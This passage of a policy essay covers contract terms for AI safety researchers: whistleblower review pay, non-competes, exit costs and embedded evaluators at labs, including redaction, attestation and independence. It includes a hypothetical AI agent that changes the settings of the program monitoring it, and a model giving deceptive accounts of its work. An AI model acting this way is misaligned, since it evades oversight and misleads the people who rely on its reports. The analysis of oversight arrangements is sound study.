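Pay during the review lets the researcher defend herself without using up her savings. For a hypothetical researcher earning $400,000 a year in salary and $1 million a year in vesting equity, the 40 days from the written reasons to the latest possible decision would cost the lab about $153,000. She also remains an employee during the review, which can matter if she holds an American H-1B work visa, because visa holders generally have at most 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or make other arrangements. The fixed deadline prevents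 either side from benefiting from delay.

The outside recipient could be an independent director, a public body or a nonprofit that the lab trusts with confidential information. It should have to acknowledge each report and say by a set deadline whether it will act, because the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied often doubted that anyone would. The recipient also needs enough access to check a report. Otherwise it can only relay the researcher's claims to the executives she is complaining about.

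The contract should state which topics researchers may discuss with evaluators and through which channel. Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, according to Hindustan Times. A list of exclusions is better than a list of permitted topics because neither the researcher nor the evaluator can predict what an investigation will need. The evaluator's own contract with the lab should cover what it may publish from these conversations.

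The choice of messaging channel would have mattered in October. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and they do limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. But they also make a leak investigation harder and leave an innocent researcher without a record to clear her name. The lab could provide an encrypted channel and let the evaluator's organisation keep a second copy of the messages, so that neither side could quietly delete the evidence.

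### Whether the clause would protect leakers or poor researchers

A lab will probably object that some employees would abuse these terms. A researcher who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a trivial concern the week before, and someone who sold secrets could claim to be a whistleblower. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. A lab can't let someone it suspects of espionage keep reading its source code for 40 days.

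Under the clause, the lab can cut off a suspected researcher's access within minutes, and it can call the police if it has evidence of theft. It only has to keep paying the researcher until the reviewer decides. Giving secrets to a competitor or a journalist would still be serious misconduct, because the clause lets researchers report only to the named recipient and hold discussions only with appointed evaluators.

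A trivial report would do little to protect an underperforming researcher if her manager had already given her a written warning. The reviewer only has to decide whether the lab would have dismissed her anyway, and an earlier warning is good evidence that it would have. The contract could also exclude reports that she knew to be false, but it should not exclude reports that turn out to be mistaken, because researchers often have to raise a concern before they can be sure.

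A lab may also object that some leak investigations must include personal phones. The contract could let an outside examiner search a phone for named documents or for messages with a named person, and show the lab only the matches. Under such a term, OpenAI could have had the researchers' phones searched for Astra's secrets without giving its own security staff access to everything else on them.

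The clause still has drawbacks. Managers who dislike paperwork may keep mediocre researchers too long, which is a serious problem on a team that looks for dangerous faults. A lab might also become more cautious about hiring. But British and German employers already have to justify dismissals, and several leading labs have experience with such rules because they have large offices in London. The lab could limit these drawbacks by applying the full clause only after a six-month trial period, as long as the protection for people who report concerns starts on the first day. Coxon's four months at Anthropic show how soon a new researcher may have concerns to report.

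## Agreeing the terms of leaving

A researcher who keeps her job after a dispute still has to work with the managers who wanted her gone, so she may prefer to leave. The terms of leaving matter even if she stays. Albert Hirschman, an economist, argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints are more effective when the people making them could go elsewhere. A researcher who would lose little by leaving risks less when she refuses an improper request, and a manager who knows this has less reason to make one.

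Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year and has $1.5 million of unvested equity. Her contract also bars her from working for any other AI organisation for a year after she leaves, and the lab would not pay her during that year. Leaving would therefore cost her $2 million. Her manager asks her to sign a report that describes a serious fault as minor, and she would give up as much as $1 million to avoid signing it. She signs because leaving would cost twice that, but she would refuse if leaving cost $750,000.

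Hirschman also warned that the people who care most about a problem may be the first to leave, and then nobody is left to complain about it. A lab whose most cautious researchers can easily leave might end up with a less cautious safety team. But a researcher who can't afford to leave can't do much to restrain the lab either.

### What makes leaving expensive

A non-compete clause forbids an employee to work for a rival, or start one, for a set time after the job ends. The lab usually doesn't pay her during that time. A long notice period has a similar effect, but she remains an employee until it ends. The lab may put her on garden leave for some or all of the notice period, which means it pays her but keeps her away from its own work and any rival's. She still owes the lab an employee's loyalty during garden leave, so she generally can't start a new job or publish without its consent.

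She also loses her unvested equity, and she may lose vested stock options too. Many companies give people who leave only 90 days to exercise their options, partly because some options lose favourable treatment under American tax law after three months. Suppose she has 20,000 options with an exercise price of $10, and the unlisted shares are worth $60 each, so her gain on paper is $1 million. To keep it, she must pay the lab $200,000, and at a tax rate of 40% she could owe another $400,000 on shares she can't yet sell. If she can't find $600,000 within 90 days, she loses the options.

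On her last day, a researcher also loses access to the lab's models, logs and code. The lab usually owns even the code she wrote, so she may have to rebuild ordinary tools from scratch and be able to show that she did not copy them.

### American law on non-competes

California has long treated non-competes as void, with very limited exceptions. Section 16600.5 of the state's *Business and Professions Code* extends this to contracts signed anywhere, and forbids employers from trying to enforce them even if the job was outside the state. An employee can sue for damages and recover legal fees if she wins.

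Courts outside California don't have to follow its ban on non-competes. Greenberg Traurig's *First Circuit Denies Extraterritorial Effect of California Noncompete Law* (2024) describes the case of a manager at DraftKings, a Massachusetts betting company, who moved to California to join a competitor. A federal appeals court let DraftKings enforce his non-compete under Massachusetts law. Clark Hill's *DraftKings Case Shows Limitations of California's Noncompete Ban* points out that he had never worked for DraftKings from California, so the ruling may not apply to everyone. An anonymous legal post, *Liability Knows No Borders* (2026), interprets a recent North Carolina decision as a sign that California's law can reach further. A researcher who signs a non-compete in Boston or London may still be bound by it after moving to San Francisco.

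No federal rule will settle the question soon. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule banning nearly all non-competes in April 2024, but a Texas court blocked it that August. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. Ferguson (2025) thought the agency had no authority to issue the ban, which he said would have cancelled thirty million contracts (*Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*). A bill in Congress with a similar aim has not moved since June 2025, according to National Law Review's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* (2026).

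The states therefore make the rules, and they have moved in opposite directions. The table draws on the National Law Review's survey, Mayer Brown's *Recent Developments In US Noncompete Law* (2026) and, for Virginia, the National Law Review's *A Patchwork Intensifies* (2026).

| State | Rule on non-competes | What it means for a highly paid researcher |
|---|---|---|
| California | Void | She can join a rival the next day |
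| Washington | Void from 30 June 2027, including clauses signed earlier | She may have to wait until then |
| Virginia | Since July 2026, unenforceable after a dismissal without cause, unless the employer pays severance it disclosed at signing | No help if she resigns |
| Colorado | Allowed for highly paid staff where needed to protect trade secrets | The clause may bind her |
| Florida | Since July 2025, up to four years for people paid over twice the local average, and presumed valid | She must prove that the clause should not apply |

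Washington matters to the AI industry because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026) also counts as a non-compete any term that makes someone forfeit pay or benefits because of where she works next. A lab could not cancel a researcher's vested shares because she joined a competitor. Ordinary vesting is probably still allowed, since she would lose her unvested shares whatever she did next. The penalty is the greater of $5,000 and her actual losses, plus legal costs.

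California also generally bars contracts signed since January 2026 from requiring employees to pay their employer because the job ended, though Mayer Brown notes an exception for some signing bonuses. This should make it harder for a lab to pay a retention bonus upfront and demand it back if a researcher leaves early, but the lab can still withhold the bonus until she has stayed long enough.

### Google DeepMind and British law

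Google can't enforce non-competes against its staff in California, but it has used them in London. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reported in 2025 that non-compete clauses at Google DeepMind kept staff, especially those working on Gemini, from joining rivals for months. Some senior researchers faced a year of paid garden leave. One former employee asked who would want to hire someone who couldn't start for a year, which they called "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said people at DeepMind regularly asked him how to escape their contracts. He urged others not to sign them. Google replied that its contracts matched market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

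These restrictions have not stopped senior people from leaving. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, announced that he would join Anthropic "after taking some time to recharge", according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. His announcement did not mention a non-compete, so the break may have been his own choice. Someone with his reputation can also find an employer willing to wait, but a junior safety researcher may not be able to.

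That autumn, British staff protested against another exit term, a lifetime ban on criticising Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported that a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce the ban against people who leave. Google removed the lifetime element for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged.

English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. The law sets no maximum length and does not require the employer to pay the employee while the restriction lasts, according to Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026). A researcher can challenge a clause she thinks is too broad, but she would risk the legal costs, and her new employer would have to wait for the result.

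In November 2025 the Department for Business and Trade asked for views on four options for restricting non-compete clauses: a ban, a limit on length, a ban below a salary threshold, or a threshold combined with a limit. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) supported the last option. Crossland Solicitors' *Reforming non-compete clauses* (2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation, saying that some businesses had "gone too far". The government has since said the change will cover the whole economy, but it has not chosen an option or a start date, and it plans to set out its position in early 2027. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) lists what the government left undecided.

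A ban on non-competes below a salary threshold would not help most AI researchers. The government's paper gave £125,140 as an example threshold, according to CMS's *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*, and OpenAI's British subsidiary pays several times that on average. A three-month limit on non-competes would help researchers much more, unless employers got around it. When an earlier government proposed such a limit in 2023, some employers adopted longer notice periods and garden leave instead, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026). The government is now consulting on wider restrictive practices, which may include both. It also asked whether reform should cover other workplace contracts, such as equity awards. If reform doesn't cover them, a lab could move the restriction from the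 employment contract into the equity plan.

### How much non-competes hold people back

The best-known evidence on non-competes comes from Michigan, which had banned them since 1905. In 1985 the state passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban, apparently by accident. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers, comparing Michigan with other states that did not enforce non-competes, before and after the repeal.

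Inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to the others. The effect was stronger for people who specialised in a narrow technical field or whose skills were most useful to their current firm. Many safety researchers fit both descriptions. Legislators changed the rule by accident, so the change probably did not reflect some other trend in the labour market, though Marx and colleagues still had to adjust for the state's dependence on car manufacturing. The study covers only people who patented repeatedly, decades ago, and does not measure whether those who stayed became more reluctant to disagree with their managers.

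Non-competes are common even where courts won't enforce them. *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2021) surveyed 11,505 people in 2014 and found that nearly one in five was bound by a non-compete. Rates were similar in states that refuse to enforce the clauses. Only about 10% of those who signed had negotiated over the clause, and about a third first saw it after accepting the job. Irwin Mitchell's *Is the government going to ban non-compete clauses?* reports that about five million people in Britain, or 26% of workers, have one.

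An employer that includes a void clause probably expects some employees to obey it, although some companies may just use the same form in every state. A researcher should therefore ask the lab to delete the clause, even in California. Otherwise a future employer may see it and hesitate to hire her, and she may have to pay a lawyer to explain why it is void.

### The case for non-competes

There is a serious case for non-competes, because a researcher who has spent two years learning how a lab trains its models can't forget it when she joins a rival. She may use that knowledge without copying a file or meaning to break a promise, and her old employer would struggle to prove it. Goodwin Procter says English law may accept a short non-compete where sensitive knowledge is hard to separate from someone's experience. A lawyer also warned in City AM's *Lawyers raise red flags over Labour’s non-compete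 shake-up* that employers who can't restrict departures may tell their staff less. For a safety researcher, that could mean losing access to the models she needs to study.

Employers also say that non-competes protect their investment in training. A company that teaches an employee valuable general skills may lose her to a competitor before it has recovered the cost. Critics who want stricter secrecy to slow the race between labs may welcome non-competes as another way to slow it.

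Confidentiality law already gives a lab much of the protection that a non-compete would. A lab can sue a former employee who takes or uses its trade secrets, and an American federal court can order her not to use them. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court may also limit her new job if there is evidence that she threatens to misuse secrets, but not merely because of what she knows. So a non-compete mainly adds protection against misuse that the lab can't detect or prove.

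The value of non-competes to labs is uncertain, but OpenAI and Anthropic both grew up in California, which doesn't enforce them. Several OpenAI employees left at the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed about safety, and founded Anthropic soon afterwards. A one-year non-compete would have made them wait until late 2021. Californian labs have still attracted enormous investment and spent heavily on their staff. This history doesn't support the claim that labs can't invest without non-competes, though someone who thinks Anthropic made the AI race worse could see it as an argument for them.

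The case is even weaker for a researcher who joins a university or a nonprofit that tests models. She takes the same knowledge with her, but her new employer has no competing product that could benefit from it.

### What to ask for on leaving

A researcher could ask for these terms when she joins, with illustrative figures:

> The researcher may resign for good reason if the lab cancels or materially weakens a safety commitment listed in the annex. If she does, half of her unvested equity will vest and she will receive three months' salary as severance. If the lab keeps her from other work after she resigns, it will pay her full salary for as long as the restriction lasts, up to 12 months, and count any severance towards that pay. Whatever her reason for leaving, her equity will vest up to her last day, and she may exercise vested options for ten years from their grant. Under the publication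 clause, she may finish and publish the projects that she and the lab list when she leaves. She may permanently use, free of charge, any code and methods she developed that contain no secret listed in the annex. No restriction will keep her from safety research, teaching or evaluation at an organisation that neither trains nor sells frontier models.

**Resignation for good reason** comes from executives' contracts, which often treat someone who resigns after a pay cut or demotion as if the company had dismissed her without cause. This clause treats a broken safety commitment the same way. In Britain, an employee who resigns because her employer has seriously breached her contract can claim that it dismissed her, and the employer generally loses the right to enforce its non-compete. A promise in a lab's public policy is rarely part of her contract, but listing it in the annex would help her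 show that it is.

Severance gives a departing researcher time to look for work that fits her principles instead of taking the first offer. Labs often pay it in exchange for a promise of silence, so the contract should fix the amount in advance, without that condition. Paid leave during any period of restriction is more expensive, but it makes the lab decide whether each month of restriction is worth a month's salary. If not, the lab can release her immediately and owe only the severance.

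**Vesting up to the last day**, or pro rata vesting, matters most when equity vests in large instalments. Suppose a researcher is due 1,200 shares at the end of each year and leaves after nine months. With pro rata vesting, she would receive 900 shares instead of none. If her shares already vest monthly, pro rata vesting adds very little, and she needs the extra vesting that comes with a good-reason resignation.

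**A long exercise window** lets her wait for a listing or a tender offer before paying for her options, so in the earlier example she would no longer need to find $600,000 in 90 days. She may lose the tax advantage, and other shareholders may object that former staff keep profiting from growth they did not contribute to. The objection is fair, but she earned those options through past work, and a colleague with $600,000 to spare could have kept the same gain.

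A departing researcher needs more than permission to finish and publish her work, because she can't repair a flawed experiment without the model. A lab will sensibly refuse to give a former employee remote access to an unreleased system, particularly if she has joined a competitor. Instead, it could let a colleague run a limited number of experiments for her over 60 days, and it could keep the tested version of the model until she publishes. If the lab refuses to run the experiments, she should be free to publish what she has and explain what is missing.

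**The licence to code and methods** stops the lab from delaying a departing researcher's next project by withholding ordinary tools. It should cover a program that counts misleading answers, for example, but not one that reveals how the lab trained the model. Limiting it to her own work avoids the loss of value that a broader claim caused in the earlier hold-up example. She can avoid many disputes by asking the lab to release general-purpose tools as open source while she still works there.

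**The exception for public-interest work** should depend on what an organisation does, because its legal form is a poor guide. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a company can evaluate models without building any. An evaluator may still apply its own cooling-off rules before letting a researcher assess her former lab.

The table shows how some of these rights would change the cost of leaving for the researcher with $1.5 million of unvested equity. It counts only the first year's income, leaves out the three months' severance, and assumes that a nonprofit would pay her $200,000.

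| Terms | Equity lost | Salary lost | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit rights | $1,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| She may work for a nonprofit | $1,500,000 | $300,000 | $1,800,000 |
| A year of paid leave | $1,500,000 | None | $1,500,000 |
| Half the equity vests | $750,000 | $500,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Paid leave and half the equity | $750,000 | None | $750,000 |

Equity accounts for three-quarters of the original cost, and a ban on non-competes would not reduce that loss. In California, where she could start a new job immediately, leaving would still cost her $1.5 million. A rival lab might replace the lost equity to recruit her, but a university or a nonprofit evaluator almost certainly couldn't. Without exit rights, an unhappy safety researcher therefore has a strong financial reason to move to another lab instead of to an organisation that checks labs.

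### Defining a dropped safety commitment

The right to resign for good reason is the most open to abuse. Each resignation would cost the lab $1.25 million in equity and pay if the lab also kept the researcher on leave for the full year. Someone who already has an offer from a rival could wait for a small change to a safety policy, claim it as good reason to resign, and leave with $750,000 of extra shares. If 20 researchers did this together the week before a launch, the lab would owe up to $25 million and have nobody left to finish the tests.

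A lab might also respond by promising less, as with the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and this would hurt outsiders who rely on the same commitments. To reduce that risk, the annex should list only a few commitments, all of which the lab has already made and which matter to the researcher's job.

The wording must also be precise enough for someone else to judge. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its secured compute would have been a poor trigger because nobody had agreed how to calculate the 20%. A promise to run a named test before every launch, or to deliver a stated number of chip-hours each quarter, would work better. The table applies the clause to some invented changes.

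| Change at the lab | Good reason to resign? |
|---|---|
| It launches a model without a test that the annex requires | Yes, even if it runs the test afterwards |
| It replaces that test with a stricter one | No |
| It cuts the team's guaranteed computing time by half | Yes, unless it restores the time by the deadline |
| It drops the test because a new law forbids it | No |
| Its chief executive plays down AI risk in an interview | No |

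Many American executives' contracts follow a tax rule under which the employee must report a problem within 90 days and the company then has at least 30 days to fix it. A safety researcher's contract could use the same periods and send disputes to the referee from the publication clause. The referee would decide whether the change materially weakened the commitment and would disregard the researcher's motives, because someone with a rival offer can also have a good reason to leave.

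A cap on how many researchers may use the right would encourage them to race to resign first. A better protection for the lab is to require a departing researcher to stay for up to 60 days to hand over unfinished tests, as long as she does not have to approve the launch she objects to. The extra equity could also vest in instalments over the following year, which would spread the cost if a whole team left.

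The lab may want to withhold the extra equity from anyone who joins a competitor. From June 2027, that condition would probably count as a non-compete in Washington, because employees would forfeit compensation if they took another job. The lab could instead offer everyone who leaves a smaller share, say a quarter of their unvested equity. With that share and paid leave, the researcher in the example would lose $1,125,000 by leaving, and she would sign the report.

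## Contracts for outside evaluators who work inside a lab

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but assesses a lab's models and practices from inside, usually on the lab's own computers. She may have recently left a job at the same lab. The lab can't cut her salary or cancel her shares, but it can decide which models and documents she sees, which employees she meets and what her organisation may publish.

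### From confidential tests to public pledges

Labs used to let evaluators test a model but not examine the company itself. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that assessors of its o3 model received early versions and the final launch candidates. This access came with confidentiality obligations. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report.

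Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, thinks testing a model just before launch is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider with access only to the model can't examine.

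In early 2026 several companies gave METR broader access, sharing their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version.

That summer METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents. The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August and gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. It received a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI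 could redact, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this. A right to return and test the fixes would have let them check.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman said that month that OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

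Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. In one of them, it asked for time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Then, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and outside auditors.

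The accord commits OpenAI to much less than Altman promised. According to ITPro, OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could arrange these without giving assessors anything like an employee's access. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it cited the accord but not Altman's pledge, which thezvi took as a sign that it was retreating from the pledge.

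### What the evaluators obtained

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both negotiated for significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings could leak trade secrets. This dispute is hard to avoid, since a fact about how a lab trains a model can be both valuable to a rival and necessary for judging the risk. But a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in them. CNA published the Reuters report as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

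Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of those organisations, Apollo Research and the nonprofit lab Transluce, described their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. The table compares the three agreements whose public terms are most detailed. It also draws on press coverage, including Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

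| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Material on agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the lab may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed list, though Transluce may ask for more |
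| Talks with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like a colleague | Only staff OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo may suggest names | Only staff OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Limits disclosure | METR may publicly dispute redactions without revealing the content | Apollo may explain what it could not assess, and why | Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI declined, and the effect |

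METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest of the three, mainly because it lets METR see everything that Anthropic's risk assessors see unless it falls into a listed category, while Apollo and Transluce can see only what OpenAI has agreed to show them. Evaluators can't list in advance everything an investigation will need, so they will probably miss more under OpenAI's terms. Anthropic withholds model architecture because METR's staff may also work with its competitors, but says it generally tries to share even that, after internal approval, when it really matters.

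The other agreements are narrower or vaguer. METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR would set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI find faults during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will evaluate models at Anthropic and try to make them misbehave.

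### Who pays the evaluators

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it relies on donations. It accepts free access and tokens, the units in which companies charge for using their models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would also raise its ordinary costs. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks.

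Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, or at least $200 million a year. That is less than 1% of Accenture's 2025 revenue of about $70 billion, but the contract is very large for a specialist unit like Faculty, whose managers would have far more to lose than Accenture's shareholders if Anthropic ended it.

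On the day Anthropic announced this deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what makes embedded evaluators independent. They set three minimum conditions. An evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. In December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude. An evaluator whose parent company sells services built on a model has a reason to play down the model's faults, even if its fee is fixed. Accenture could reduce the conflict by having people outside that business oversee Faculty's reports, but it would have to give up the business to remove the conflict entirely.

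Goodfire came close to failing the first condition. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. Its refusal is some evidence that it values its independence. But thezvi thinks its work at OpenAI looks a lot like ordinary contract work, and that description seems right because the project's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Such work can make models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

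METR appears to meet all three conditions, but critics still question its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The conditions cover money and ownership, so meeting them doesn't resolve a complaint about friendships and shared beliefs. Anthropic's own test requires that an evaluator hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's six staff depend on Anthropic operationally in one sense, because they need its systems to do their work.

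### One finding on its way to print

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it can establish the information independently or if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo assessor that an AI agent changed the settings of the program that was monitoring it during an internal coding task. Her team restored the settings and did not investigate. This hypothetical incident bears directly on one of the four claims Apollo is checking, that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. The table shows how the agreement's terms would apply to it.

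| Stage | How the finding could be lost | What readers would still learn |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | OpenAI has not authorised the engineer to talk to Apollo, so she says nothing | Nothing |
| The scope | The agent used a model, or worked in a month, that the agreement does not cover | That Apollo could not assess that model or period |
| The evidence | OpenAI withholds the agent's logs because they reveal how it trains models | That OpenAI withheld evidence, and how this affected the conclusion |
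| The attestation | Apollo can't confirm the remark, and OpenAI declines to | That OpenAI declined, and how this limits the conclusion |
| The redaction | OpenAI removes the log entries that prove the change | The conclusion, with less support |

Disclosing limits protects the finding fairly well in the last three stages, because Apollo knows what is missing and can tell readers. It can't help in the first stage, because if the engineer never speaks, Apollo doesn't know that evidence is missing. Its statement that it found no subversion during internal use may then be honest but wrong.

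She has reasons to stay silent. If she is not on OpenAI's list and approaches the assessors herself, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She will also know that in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked with outside organisations. Korbak and colleagues wrote that staff no longer know what is allowed.

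The request for attestation also puts her at risk. If only four people knew about the changed settings, Apollo can hardly ask OpenAI to confirm the story without revealing that one of them talked. Apollo could ask for the logs first, or ask everyone on the team the same questions, but both take time in a four-month project.

Attestation helps because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours about other teams, and a company can reasonably object if a report presents a lunchtime remark as fact. Readers also have more reason to trust an attestation than an anonymous remark, because the company would damage itself badly by formally confirming something false. But OpenAI can decline to attest to a remark either because it is wrong or because it is right but embarrassing, and readers can't tell which.

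A stricter rule could require the lab to respond in writing within ten working days by confirming the statement, denying it or explaining why it can't tell. A denial would carry the same formal weight as a confirmation. The evaluator could publish the statement with the lab's answer beside it, after removing any secrets. If the lab missed the deadline, the evaluator could publish the statement marked as unconfirmed.

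The agreement could also let evaluators choose whom they interview and keep the names from the lab. METR included private staff interviews in the terms it proposed to developers on 14 October. A lab may fear that an employee will reveal a secret unrelated to safety. It can address this by giving staff a short list of forbidden subjects and having the evaluator sign a confidentiality agreement, much as Anthropic has done with METR.

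### Redactions and approval

A lab's power to redact a report matters less if the evaluator can say how the redactions changed it. METR's 5 November report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows how this can work, although it was separate from the embedded agreement. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

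Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates of the acceleration in AI development. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drove the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help others speed up, and so increase the risks. He also said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

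The redactions left METR's main conclusion intact, and readers know that evidence is missing. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, by contrast, the evaluators could not disclose the redactions. But this is a weak test of whether Anthropic would let METR publish bad news, because Anthropic was about to list its shares and investors may have been glad to hear that its models were improving so quickly. A report that Anthropic had ignored a warning from its own monitors would be a stronger test.

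Newer evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers of access:

- **First tier.** Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier.** They see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute.
- **Third tier.** They have similar publication rights and an employee's access. METR is in this tier.

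SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights afterwards. Anthropic will therefore judge the new review while deciding whether to allow its publication and whether to give SecureBio these better terms. This gives SecureBio a reason to write a gentler review, even if nobody at Anthropic wants one.

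Anthropic needs to find out whether a new organisation can keep a secret, especially about biological weapons, where a careless paragraph could help someone do great harm. It could test this without a veto over the organisation's conclusions. The agreement could give SecureBio second-tier rights automatically after, say, six months without a security breach. During those six months Anthropic could remove hazardous details, but SecureBio would keep the right to publish its conclusions and to say that it had worked under first-tier rules.

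Transluce accepted a different restriction. It will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about internal-only models. Access to such models is an important reason to work inside a lab, since Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may arise long before release. If Transluce found that the unreleased model gave deceptive accounts of its work and the released ones did not, its public report could describe only the released models. Transluce could say that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions, but readers would not know how.

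OpenAI has agreed to send Transluce's complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release. This makes the restriction less serious because the committee would learn about the lying model, though the public would still depend on it to act.

### Disputes, delays and cooling-off periods

The same committee also hears disputes. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises it with its contact at the company, then with executives and the committee. If that fails, it can go directly to the committee. This is better than letting the executive who refused a request decide the appeal, but the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, so it is less independent than a referee both sides chose in advance. Transluce's account also includes no deadline for the committee's decision. A dispute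 that took four weeks to resolve would use up most of a six-week pilot, which is nearly as bad as a refusal.

Publication can also be delayed after the work ends. OpenAI's protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods", and in its September principles the company asks for time to fix findings. If Transluce's pilot starts on 1 December, it ends on 12 January. With hypothetical limits of 30 days for OpenAI to request redactions and another 60 to fix problems, Transluce's report could appear on 12 April. OpenAI might by then have replaced the models that Transluce tested.

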